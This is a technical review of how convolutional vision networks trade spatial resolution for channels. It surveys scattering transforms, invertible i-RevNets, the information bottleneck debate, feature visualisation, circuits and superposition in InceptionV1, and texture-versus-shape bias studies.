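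| Window width | Channels | Values per pixel | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1.75 | 95.1% | 4.9% | none |
| 8 | 127 | 1.98 | 76.3% | 21.9% | 1.5% |
| 32 | 391 | 0.38 | 44.6% | 45.3% | 8.9% |
| 128 | 799 | 0.05 | 0% | 73.4% | 22.0% |

The blurred picture alone holds nearly all the energy with a 2-pixel window but none with a 128-pixel window, because the larger window covers the whole picture and Bruna and Mallat had set each picture's mean to 0. All the energy has then moved into the other channels. Extra channels can therefore "compensate" for lost resolution, as LeCun and colleagues put it, in the precise sense that they hold the energy the blurred picture loses, which is unrelated to the amount of computation. The third order never holds more than 4% of the energy, so two layers are enough for most purposes.

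At the widest window, the transform keeps 95% of the image's energy but must lose much of its information, since it outputs only a twentieth as many numbers as the image has pixels. Each step can be inverted on its own, because the overlapping wavelets are redundant enough to recover what the absolute value removes. But the network drops its deepest unblurred layer, and small errors accumulate when the steps are inverted in sequence, so the whole transform can't be inverted exactly.

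What it gains in exchange is a guarantee. If a distortion moves the pixels of a picture, the output changes by at most a constant times the number of layers, times the size of the picture, times

(largest displacement ÷ window width) + (largest local stretch).

Moving every pixel by 2 positions under a 64-pixel window contributes 2/64, or about 0.03. A smooth distortion that stretches no part of the picture by more than 3% adds about another 0.03.

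A representation that doesn't change when a picture shifts can still change a lot when the picture is slightly stretched. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, and the strengths of the waves don't change when the picture shifts. But stretching the picture by 1% turns a wave with 100 cycles across the picture into one with 99, which the transform records in a separate coefficient. Wavelets tuned to higher frequencies respond to wider bands of frequencies, so 99 and 100 cycles fall in the same band.

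The transform set records on handwritten digits and textures in 2012. The theorem depends on the choice of wavelets, so although it shows what a hierarchy can do with spatial detail, it doesn't establish that trained filters do the same.

### Folding positions into channels

A network can also shrink its grid without averaging anything. Space-to-depth downsampling moves the four values of each 2×2 block into four separate channels:

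```
 1  2  3  4          1  3      2  4      5  7      6  8
 5  6  7  8          9 11     10 12     13 15     14 16
 9 10 11 12
13 14 15 16
```

Space-to-depth splits a 4×4 grid into the same four interleaved subgrids that adaptive polyphase sampling chooses between. A stride of 2 keeps one of them, while space-to-depth keeps all four, so it preserves all sixteen numbers and is easy to reverse. A filter on the new grid can then combine values from neighbouring blocks.

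The drawback is that every later layer needs more computation. Halving the height and width without losing information leaves a quarter of the positions and requires four times the channels. A convolution with four times as many input and output channels then needs ¼ × 4 × 4 = 4 times the computation and has 16 times as many weights.

If a network quadruples its channels each time it halves the height and width of its feature maps, it keeps the same number of values, but each convolutional layer needs four times as much computation. Doing this five times would multiply the computation per layer by 1,024. Networks usually double the channels instead, which keeps the computation per layer constant but halves the number of values each time.

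### A network that loses nothing until its last step

Many researchers believed that convolutional networks succeed by progressively discarding whatever doesn't matter for the task. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this by building a classifier that can't discard anything before its final step. They split each layer's values into two halves, a and b, and computed the next layer as

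new a = S(b),  new b = a + F(b),

where F is a small stack of ordinary convolutions and S is either space-to-depth downsampling or no change at all. To go backwards, one first undoes S to get b, then subtracts F(b) from the new b to get a.

F doesn't have to be invertible. Suppose a = 5, b = 2, F squares its input and S does nothing. The next layer holds 2 and 5 + 2² = 9. Squaring loses a number's sign, but the next layer still holds b, so one can compute 2² = 4 again and recover a = 9 − 4 = 5.

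Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet and compared them with a standard ResNet and with RevNet, an earlier reversible design that still lost information when it downsampled:

| Network | Top-1 error | Parameters | Invertible before final averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 24.7% | 26 million | no |
| RevNet, 56 layers | 25.2% | 28 million | no |
| i-RevNet, wide | 24.7% | 181 million | yes |
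| i-RevNet, 300 layers | 26.7% | 29 million | yes |

The wide version matched the ResNet but needed seven times as many parameters, because it started wide and its channels quadrupled each time the resolution halved. The 300-layer version had about as many parameters as the ResNet, but its error was 2 points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues hadn't explored many settings and thought more engineering could narrow this gap. The i-RevNets took about a third longer to run than plain RevNets.

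The 300-layer network ends with 3,072 channels on a 7×7 grid, or 150,528 values, the same number as in the 224×224 colour image. Jacobsen and colleagues ran the network backwards from this layer and recovered the ImageNet validation pictures with an average relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the rounding error of the arithmetic.

Deeper features still separated the classes better. On 100 ImageNet classes, linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on features averaged over the grid became more accurate with depth, much as they did in a ResNet. The final features could be reduced to about 200 dimensions before accuracy fell noticeably.

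i-RevNets show that a network can classify well without losing information layer by layer. They halve their grids as often as an ordinary network does, so shrinking the grid does not in itself lose information.

A classifier still discards nearly everything at the end, because the network averages its 49 positions and then reduces 3,072 numbers to 1,000 scores. The result is only about when this loss happens. Keeping everything until then also lowered accuracy or required more parameters, and the network doesn't preserve everything equally well.

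Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the final layer responds to small changes of a picture in every direction. For a typical picture, 1,000 of the 150,528 directions accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. The network shrinks most kinds of variation almost to nothing. If it multiplies some detail by 0.001, dividing by 0.001 restores the detail, but also turns an error of 0.01 in the output into an error of 10 in the picture. The input can be recovered accurately only from nearly exact output values, so much of the detail is lost to a decoder that has to cope with noise.

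Some tasks, such as restoring damaged images, depend on fine spatial detail. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?* that restoration requires an invertible network, and they built one that uses space-to-depth steps. On photographs of faces with heavy added noise, it reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.1 decibels (higher means closer to the original), compared with 26.7 and 26.5 for two standard networks with more parameters. The networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of invertibility. The paper's subtitle calls invertibility "indispensable", which is too strong, because a network can safely give two inputs the same representation if one of them never occurs in practice.

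### What ordinary classifiers keep

Ordinary networks aren't invertible. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of its input each layer loses. They fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch of values that a filter covers from the layer's output at that position. The score is the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovers on new images.

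In seven of nine ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the first layer scored about 1.0, while the last layer with filters wider than 1×1 scored 0.1 to 0.4. In MobileNetV2 the score fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose back to 0.79 at the end.

Depth itself wasn't the best predictor. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions in which a layer's input patches really vary (enough to cover 98% of the variance) and divided by the number of output channels. The higher this ratio, the less the decoder recovered, in every network with enough layers to analyse. Four ResNet-50 layers with the same nominal size show the effect:

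| Directions per output channel | Variance recovered |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 7.6 | 0.38 |

Much of what survives therefore depends on having enough channels. Training matters less than one might expect. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's trained filters with random ones, the average score changed by at most about 0.1. Trained filters kept slightly less than random ones in 10 of the 13 networks they tested, which included some trained on smaller datasets.

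These scores understate what a layer keeps, because the decoder receives only the 128 outputs at one position, while a 3×3 filter over 128 channels covers 1,152 values. Neighbouring outputs depend on overlapping patches, so they can also carry information about those values, and at stride 1 the whole layer produces as many values as it receives. More powerful decoders also recovered more from the layers that compress the most.

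Another experiment tested whether an object's absolute position survives global average pooling. It would not survive if every layer were exactly equivariant to translation, but real layers break equivariance at the borders of the grid and wherever the stride is greater than one, so a network could learn channels that respond more strongly in one part of the image than in another.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed a small CIFAR-10 photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to report which cell it was in. Using only the channel averages, the network was right 100% of the time on grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 cells.

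Another version of the network was trained with its channels randomly shuffled after averaging, so the last layer couldn't rely on any particular channel. Its accuracy at identifying position fell to 78.8% on the 3×3 grid, 37.8% on the 5×5 grid and 21.4% on the 7×7 grid, where guessing would give 2%. For naming the object, shuffling on the 7×7 grid reduced accuracy only from 82.1% to 69.9%. Identifying position therefore depends heavily on which channels respond, and identifying the object's category depends on this much less.

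Islam and colleagues had trained these networks to report location, so the 100% shows that a network can encode location in its channels, not that a classifier normally does. To test that, they froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and another trained for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a category. On top of each, they trained only a layer of 1×1 filters followed by averaging. They could still read the photograph's location from both networks, and shuffling the channels again made this fail. An ordinary classifier therefore keeps position in its channels without being trained to, at least for a picture on a black background.

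Whether the network uses this information depends on the task. Islam and colleagues flipped a street scene left to right and ranked the channels of a segmentation network by how much each channel's average changed. The intact network scored 74.0% on a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. Switching off the 500 most position-sensitive of its 2,048 channels lowered the score to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5%.

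Classifiers seem to need little information about position. Islam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a penalty for differences between the channel averages of two shifted crops of the same picture. Accuracy stayed at 72.6%, while the share of pictures that kept the same predicted label after a shift rose from 70.1% to 85.6%.

### The information bottleneck dispute

The best-known argument that networks ought to lose information is the information bottleneck theory, which Tishby and Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015. According to the theory, a good representation T holds as little information as possible about the input X and as much as possible about the label Y. In symbols, it minimises

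I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y),

where β sets how much the label counts. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that training does this by itself. Their small network learned to sort 4,096 binary patterns into two classes. At first, the information its layers held about both the input and the label rose, and then in a long second phase the information about the input fell. They argued that this compression explains why deep networks generalise, meaning that they do well on new examples. As *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) recounts, the compression phase was much shorter when they trained on less data.

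Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the same tanh network and found the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Two other ways of estimating the information showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU. Saxe and colleagues concluded that the compression came mainly from tanh, because its outputs move close to its limits of −1 and 1 as training goes on.

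Saxe and colleagues calculated the information in the tanh network by sorting each unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Suppose a tanh unit receives the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability. With a weight of 0.5, its outputs are −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into four bins and give 2 bits. With a weight of 5, the outputs all lie within 0.0001 of −1 or 1, so they fall into two bins and give 1 bit. Training tends to enlarge the weights, so the measured information falls. But the four outputs still differ in their later decimals, so a computer with enough precision could recover the input from the output.

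*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows that if a network adds no randomness and its nonlinearity is strictly increasing, as tanh is, then the true mutual information I(X; T) between the input X and a layer's output T is infinite for continuous inputs. For a finite set of inputs, it is constant for almost any weights. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, every layer holds exactly 12 bits of information about the input before, during and after training, so the layers cannot compress the input.

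Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden unit so that the information about the input could change. On handwritten digits, a network with small amounts of noise made about 50 errors, the same as one without. The information sometimes fell during training because images of the same class had moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned measurements in earlier work tracked the same clustering. This clustering is consistent with the i-RevNet, which draws images of a class together while preserving all the information about them.

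Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression matters for generalisation, and found that deep networks without any nonlinearity generalised without compressing. Compression also appeared when every training step used the whole training set, so it didn't depend on the random sampling of examples, contrary to the original theory. Part of the original intuition held up, since the hidden layers did lose information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, but they lost it while learning the relevant ones rather than in a separate phase.

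The theory has defenders, and some of the evidence against it has weakened. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the measurement to each layer's range of outputs and found compression even with activation functions that don't level off on both sides. The amount varied widely with the random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. But *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) finds compression with five different nonlinearities, but only after redefining the quantity that should fall, so its results don't show whether the original quantity falls.

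In a binary network, every unit outputs 0 or 1, so a layer's information about the input is finite, and one can estimate it by counting how often each pattern of outputs occurs. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained 375 such networks on four datasets. With 10,000 test images, the estimate works only for layers of up to about ten units, because wider layers have too many possible patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger argue that several earlier studies of larger layers mostly measured the size of their own test sets.

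Compression was common. In most of the experiments, the information about the input ended training at least 25% below its peak. But compression didn't reliably improve accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the correlation between a layer's final information about the input and the network's accuracy for 19 combinations of dataset, architecture and layer. More compressed layers went with significantly lower accuracy in 12 of them and significantly higher accuracy in 4, and the correlations ranged from 0.86 to −0.76. Nothnagel and Geiger's explanation is that a layer can become compressed by losing irrelevant detail, but also by losing information the task needs, as happens when strong regularisation keeps a network from fitting its training data.

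## What the features at each depth respond to

LeCun and colleagues expected networks to detect edges first and then combine them into larger shapes. To check whether trained networks do this, researchers need to find which pattern each channel responds to. They usually treat a channel as one unit, because every position in it uses the same filter.

### Photographs that excite a unit

The simplest way to find what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that give the unit its strongest responses. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a variant of AlexNet, the eight-layer network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They collected the nine image patches that produced the strongest responses in each unit. The nine patches for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but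 a second method showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background, not the objects in front of it.

That second method, deconvolution, traces a single response back to the pixels that caused it. It sets every other response in the layer to zero, then reverses the network's operations one at a time. Max pooling has no exact inverse, so the method records which position in each block held the maximum. A one-dimensional version of the edge filter shows the steps:

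```
input                              0   0   1   3   0   0
responses of the filter -1 0 1     1   3  -1  -3
after ReLU                         1   3   0   0
after max pooling                  3   0       (the 3 came from the second position)

undo the pooling                   0   3   0   0
apply the filter in reverse        0  -3   0   3   0   0
```

The method undoes the pooling by putting the 3 back in the second position. It then applies a ReLU, which leaves the 3 unchanged, and adds a copy of the filter, multiplied by 3, at the matching place in the input. The result marks only the dark sample and the bright sample whose difference produced the response.

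Zeiler and Fergus applied this to a random selection of units in each layer of their trained network:

| Layer | What the units responded to |
|---|---|
| 2 | corners, and edges combined with colours |
| 3 | textures such as mesh, and printed text |
| 4 | parts typical of a class, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

Features in the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training set, while those in the upper layers needed 40 to 50. Slightly shifting, enlarging or rotating a picture changed the first layer's output dramatically and the seventh layer's much less.

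Zeiler and Fergus then tested whether the classifier used the object or its surroundings by sliding a grey square over a picture. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of the correct label dropped sharply, and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball", which was also in the picture. In a picture of a car, lettering produced the strongest response in the fifth layer, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A unit's strong response is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on that unit.

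"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" also tested whether the network represents particular parts, by covering the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and measuring how much the resulting changes in a layer differed between photographs. In the fifth layer, the difference was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose and 0.107 for randomly chosen regions, so hiding an eye had a more consistent effect than hiding an arbitrary patch. By the seventh layer, the gap had almost vanished (0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073). With only five dogs, this is suggestive at best.

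The pictures also revealed aliasing in the second layer of the original AlexNet, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's stride of 4. Reducing that stride to 2 and the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 removed the aliasing and improved accuracy.

### Images made to excite a unit

Photographs that excite a unit contain many things besides the pattern it detects. Feature visualisation by optimisation avoids this by creating an image from scratch. It starts from random values x and repeatedly changes them in the direction that raises the unit's response f:

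x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x,

where η sets the size of each step. For the edge filter, the derivative with respect to each sample is the weight on that sample. Each step therefore darkens the left column and brightens the right one, which produces a picture of the edge that the filter detects. In a deep network, the derivative comes from backpropagation, with the weights held fixed.

Activation maximization applied directly to pixels mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit but that people can't interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, avoid the noise by adjusting the strengths of the waves that make up the image instead of its pixels. They also randomly shift, scale or rotate the image at each of 1,000 steps.

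Pictures of the features in MobileNet, a small convolutional network, show edges and stripes in layers 1 to 3, then honeycombs, grids and spirals in layers 5 to 8, and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes in layers 9 to 12. Features in the first five layers of a standard vision transformer also progress from dots and stripes to larger and more complex arrangements. That transformer keeps the same grid throughout, so features don't seem to need falling resolution to become more complex. The people who made these pictures also described them, and the boundary between a "texture" and an "object part" is a matter of judgement.

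### Matching units to labelled concepts

One way to decide what each unit detects, so that detectors can be counted, is to ask people. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), paid workers described the image regions that most strongly activated each unit in two networks, one trained to classify objects and the other to classify scenes such as kitchens. About 60% of the units in each layer met the study's threshold for precision. Detectors for object parts were most common around the fourth layer of the object network. The scene network had more detectors for whole objects, although its training labels included no objects.

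Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. They assembled pictures in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, enlarged its map of responses to the size of the picture, and marked the region above the threshold. They then compared this region with the region that people had marked for each concept:

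score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region), added up over all pictures.

If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 100 pixels, and 40 pixels belong to both, the score is 40/160, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share only about 8% of their pixels. The researchers report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked against each other.

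People checked the labels by looking at the patches that most strongly activated each unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes. The check covered only units for which people had agreed on an earlier written description.

| Layer | Units with an agreed description | Automatic label fits | Human description fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
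| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. But the method can find only concepts on its list, few of which suit early layers. Deeper layers may therefore seem more meaningful partly because of which concepts were chosen.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) applies the same approach to a larger network, a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. In the first layer of its last stage, units match 28 object classes and 25 kinds of part. Two layers later, units match 51 object classes and 22 kinds of part. Both layers have 512 channels and the same grid size, so the number of object classes nearly doubled with no change in resolution or feature depth.

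### From edges to a car

The methods so far show what a unit responds to but not how the network computes the response. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read the computation from the weights. A circuit, in their terms, is a group of features and the weights that connect them. Most of their examples come from InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) trained on ImageNet. After its first three convolutions, each layer runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches and joins their outputs.

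The best-studied circuit builds curves from edges:

1. The first layer, conv2d0, detects mostly edges and colour contrasts.
2. In conv2d1, some units combine an edge filter with its negative, so they respond to an edge whichever side is brighter.
3. In conv2d2, units respond to lines and very small curves, which they assemble from short pieces of edge.
4. In mixed3a, larger curve detectors appear. Each also responds weakly to curves that face the opposite way.
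5. In mixed3b, ten units detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation, and the weak opposite response has gone.

The last step uses a 5×5 grid of weights between each earlier curve detector and each later one. Where the two prefer similar orientations, the positive weights themselves form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. Here is a simplified version for an arch:

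```
-¼    1    1    1   -¼
 1   -¼   -¼   -¼    1
-¼   -¼   -¼   -¼   -¼
-¼   -¼   -¼   -¼   -¼
-¼   -¼   -¼   -¼   -¼
```

If the earlier detector gives 1 at each of the five positions along the arch and 0 elsewhere, the later unit receives 5. If the image is a texture of small arcs and the earlier detector gives 1 everywhere, the later unit receives 5 − 20 × ¼ = 0. The negative weights let the later unit distinguish one long curve from many short ones. Its weights along the arch are also negative for earlier detectors of the opposite orientation, which could explain why the weak response to that orientation disappears.

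Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested these units in more detail in *Curve Detectors*. Unit 379 responds at about 11% of the positions in ImageNet pictures. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the unit's responses, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated pictures and curves facing the wrong way. The labels matched the strength of the responses well. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output, counting both how strongly and how often it responded. Many of the other pictures contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

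Drawings of curves raised the curve detectors' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. The drawings' colour and brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in orientation or radius could alter a response by several standard deviations.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group set the weights of a small artificial network by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's do, over a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence for the account than a picture, since an account that left out something essential would probably have produced units that behave differently.

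The car detector is a unit in mixed4c, several layers later. Its weights are positive for window detectors at the top of its filter and for wheel detectors at the bottom. It also takes input from car-body detectors, according to ckodser's summary of the essay, *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*. The unit thus responds to an arrangement of parts, like the second-layer filter for the seven in the earlier example. A picture with wheels above windows would give it much less input.

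This is good evidence that the network assembles features from parts, but it doesn't cover every step from edge to car. Olah and colleagues used the network's weights to show that curves combine into circles, and that wheels and windows combine into a car, but they did not trace the steps from circles to wheels.

Another of their circuits shows how a network can become tolerant of changes in pose. Over three layers, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads in separate pathways, each of which inhibits the other. Units in the next layer respond to heads facing either way. This is an example of channel pooling, which Tomasini and colleagues found in networks trained on photographs.

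### Why channels are a poor unit of counting

InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They also found units that respond to unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. One unit in mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has channels. Suppose a layer has two units, whose outputs are (1, 0) for a dog, (0, 1) for a cat and (1, 1) for a car. The first unit responds to both dogs and cars, so its output alone doesn't identify either, but the two outputs together distinguish all three. This fails only if a dog and a cat appear together, because they also give (1, 1). A layer with hundreds of channels has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so features can share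 channels with little interference if they seldom occur together.

Bau and colleagues showed that the number of concepts found in a layer depends heavily on which directions are tested. They randomly rotated the 256-dimensional output of AlexNet's fifth layer, which mixes all the units together. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still give the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts that matched single units fell by 80%. Single units therefore match concepts much better than random directions do, though this doesn't show that every feature has its own unit.

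Sparse autoencoders search for the other directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a layer's output x from a long list of candidate features, of which only a few may be active at a time:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) × d_i,

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is its strength and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. In the example with two units, the output for a car is (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild it from the dog and cat directions at strength 1 each, a total of 2. It could also use one direction, (0.71, 0.71), at strength 1.41. The penalty favours the second option, so "car" gets a feature of its own.

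Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as the layers have units. The ten curve units in mixed3b leave gaps between the orientations they cover, and the autoencoder found curve features that fill several of these gaps. It also split a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature shrank and the other two grew.

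Gorton at first trained on single branches to save computation, assuming that each feature belongs to the branch with the most suitable filter size. Later experiments on all of mixed3b contradicted this assumption. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the 5×5 branch, and many features were spread over several branches.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) continued the work in layers mixed4a to mixed4e, using sparse autoencoders that keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. In mixed4b, the 5×5 branch mostly held features for animals in particular poses or positions. In mixed4d and mixed4e, it held features for particular species. Few of these features belonged to one branch alone. In mixed4d, features for animal parts had roughly 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch. Colour features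 were largely in a 1×1 branch.

Bozoukov also traced a chain through three layers. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs in mixed4d. The chain runs from general to specific, and some of its final features respond to body parts, so it doesn't fit a simple order from part to whole. Both studies present selected examples, not a systematic survey.

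A layer's feature depth thus need not equal the number of patterns it represents. Doubling the channels gives the network more capacity, but the number of patterns could grow by more or less than a factor of two. Sparse autoencoders don't give a definitive count, because the number of features they find depends on the dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, both of which the researcher chooses.

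### Categories within categories

A hierarchy of parts, in which wheels belong to cars, differs from a hierarchy of categories, in which orcas are whales and whales are mammals. A network might learn either one without the other. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found signs of a category hierarchy in the mistakes that ImageNet classifiers make. When they sorted the 1,000 classes by similarity, more than 98% of the errors confused one natural thing with another or one man-made thing with another. If the two groups were equal in size and the errors random, only about half would stay within a group. Each group contained smaller groups, and errors tended to stay within those too.

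"Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?" reports that early layers could separate broad groups of classes after a few passes through the training data, while later layers took much longer to develop detectors that separate single classes. It also reports that redesigning a network to use the class hierarchy cut its error by more than a third.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for category features directly. They studied DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, which carries a summary vector for the whole image through its 40 layers. They trained one sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on that vector at each layer. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it, found the smallest category in ImageNet's tree that contains them all, and calculated

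coverage = (classes that activate the feature) / (all classes in that category).

A feature that responds to every kind of whale and to nothing else has a coverage of 1. In layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. One of the few exceptions responded to seven species of bird. Its coverage was 0.119, because the smallest category containing those species has about 59 classes. By layer 36, 90 features each responded to every class in a category of several classes and to nothing else. These categories included whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

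That is less than 1% of the 12,288 features. Olson and colleagues' results show that the early layers match the category tree less closely than the later ones, although they write the opposite in their discussion. The summary vector holds almost no information in the early layers. DINOv2 keeps its grid at one size, so downsampling does not produce these categories.

### How far the pictures can be trusted

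Each method can mislead. Deconvolution uses the positions of the maxima recorded from a particular photograph, so, as Zeiler and Fergus explain, the reconstruction resembles a small piece of that photograph. Some of its lifelike detail comes from the photograph rather than from what the unit has learned.

Unconstrained optimisation finds images unlike anything in the training data, and the constraints that make the images look natural also influence what they show. But optimisation gives causal evidence that photographs can't, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the response or because the constraints favoured it.

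A unit's strongest responses are not typical. Curve unit 379 rarely responds strongly, so the nine photographs that activate it most show little about its weak responses, which are far more common. Gorton therefore sampled pictures at random from ten levels of response, from zero to the maximum, instead of relying on the top examples.

The choice of examples is harder to correct for. Zeiler and Fergus chose their units at random, but researchers who trace circuits pick the ones they can explain. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the family of curve detectors in a week but spent months on it. Its ten units are about 1% of the 1,056 in InceptionV1's first five layers. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but they call this evidence anecdotal and their general claims speculative.

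### Texture or shape

The most influential objection concerns what networks do with their features. If a network assembles shapes from parts, it might be expected to recognise objects by their shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2019 with pictures in which the two conflict. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give the shape of one category the texture of a second, such as a keyboard with the skin of an elephant. The test set had 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, made from 160 pictures that supplied shapes and 48 that supplied textures. The score, called shape bias, is

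shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s counts the answers that match the shape and n_t the answers that match the texture. People scored about 96%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet about 22%.

In the same year, Brendel and Bethge showed that a network can classify images fairly well using only small patches. Their BagNets are modified ResNet-50s in which most of the 3×3 filters are replaced with 1×1 filters, which keeps the receptive field small. In one version it is 33×33 pixels, compared with 483×483 for the ordinary ResNet-50. This version scores each patch for all 1,000 categories and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the patches can't affect its answer. The correct category was among its five highest-scoring for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. Its error of 12.4% is lower than the 16.4% with which AlexNet won the 2012 competition.

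A BagNet can detect a wheel that fits in a patch, but it can't check that the wheel is below a window. Its accuracy shows that ImageNet gives a network little incentive to learn large arrangements of parts. Ordinary networks can still learn them, and the car detector in InceptionV1 is an example.

Later studies have questioned whether the conflict test measures what it seems to. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three flaws. The texture often fills the background as well as the object, which gives it more area. The texture also carries colours and fragments of outline. Participants in the original test chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

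Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time instead of putting different kinds in conflict. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and measured what share of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6×6 grid. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. Twenty people took the same test.

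| Information suppressed | Standard ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80% | |
| Global shape | 83% | |
| Local shape | 28% | 76% |

Removing local shape was also the most disruptive change for people. Without local shape, a ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

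The pieces in the 3×3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and those in the 6×6 grid about 37. The ordinary ResNet-50 therefore seems to depend heavily on patterns about the size of an object's parts, which fit in the larger pieces but not in the smaller ones. This would make it more than a detector of fine texture, but it still has little need for the object's overall outline.

The comparison has weaknesses too. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the test left about half of the texture, so the test suppressed shape much more than texture. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so they may be unusual.

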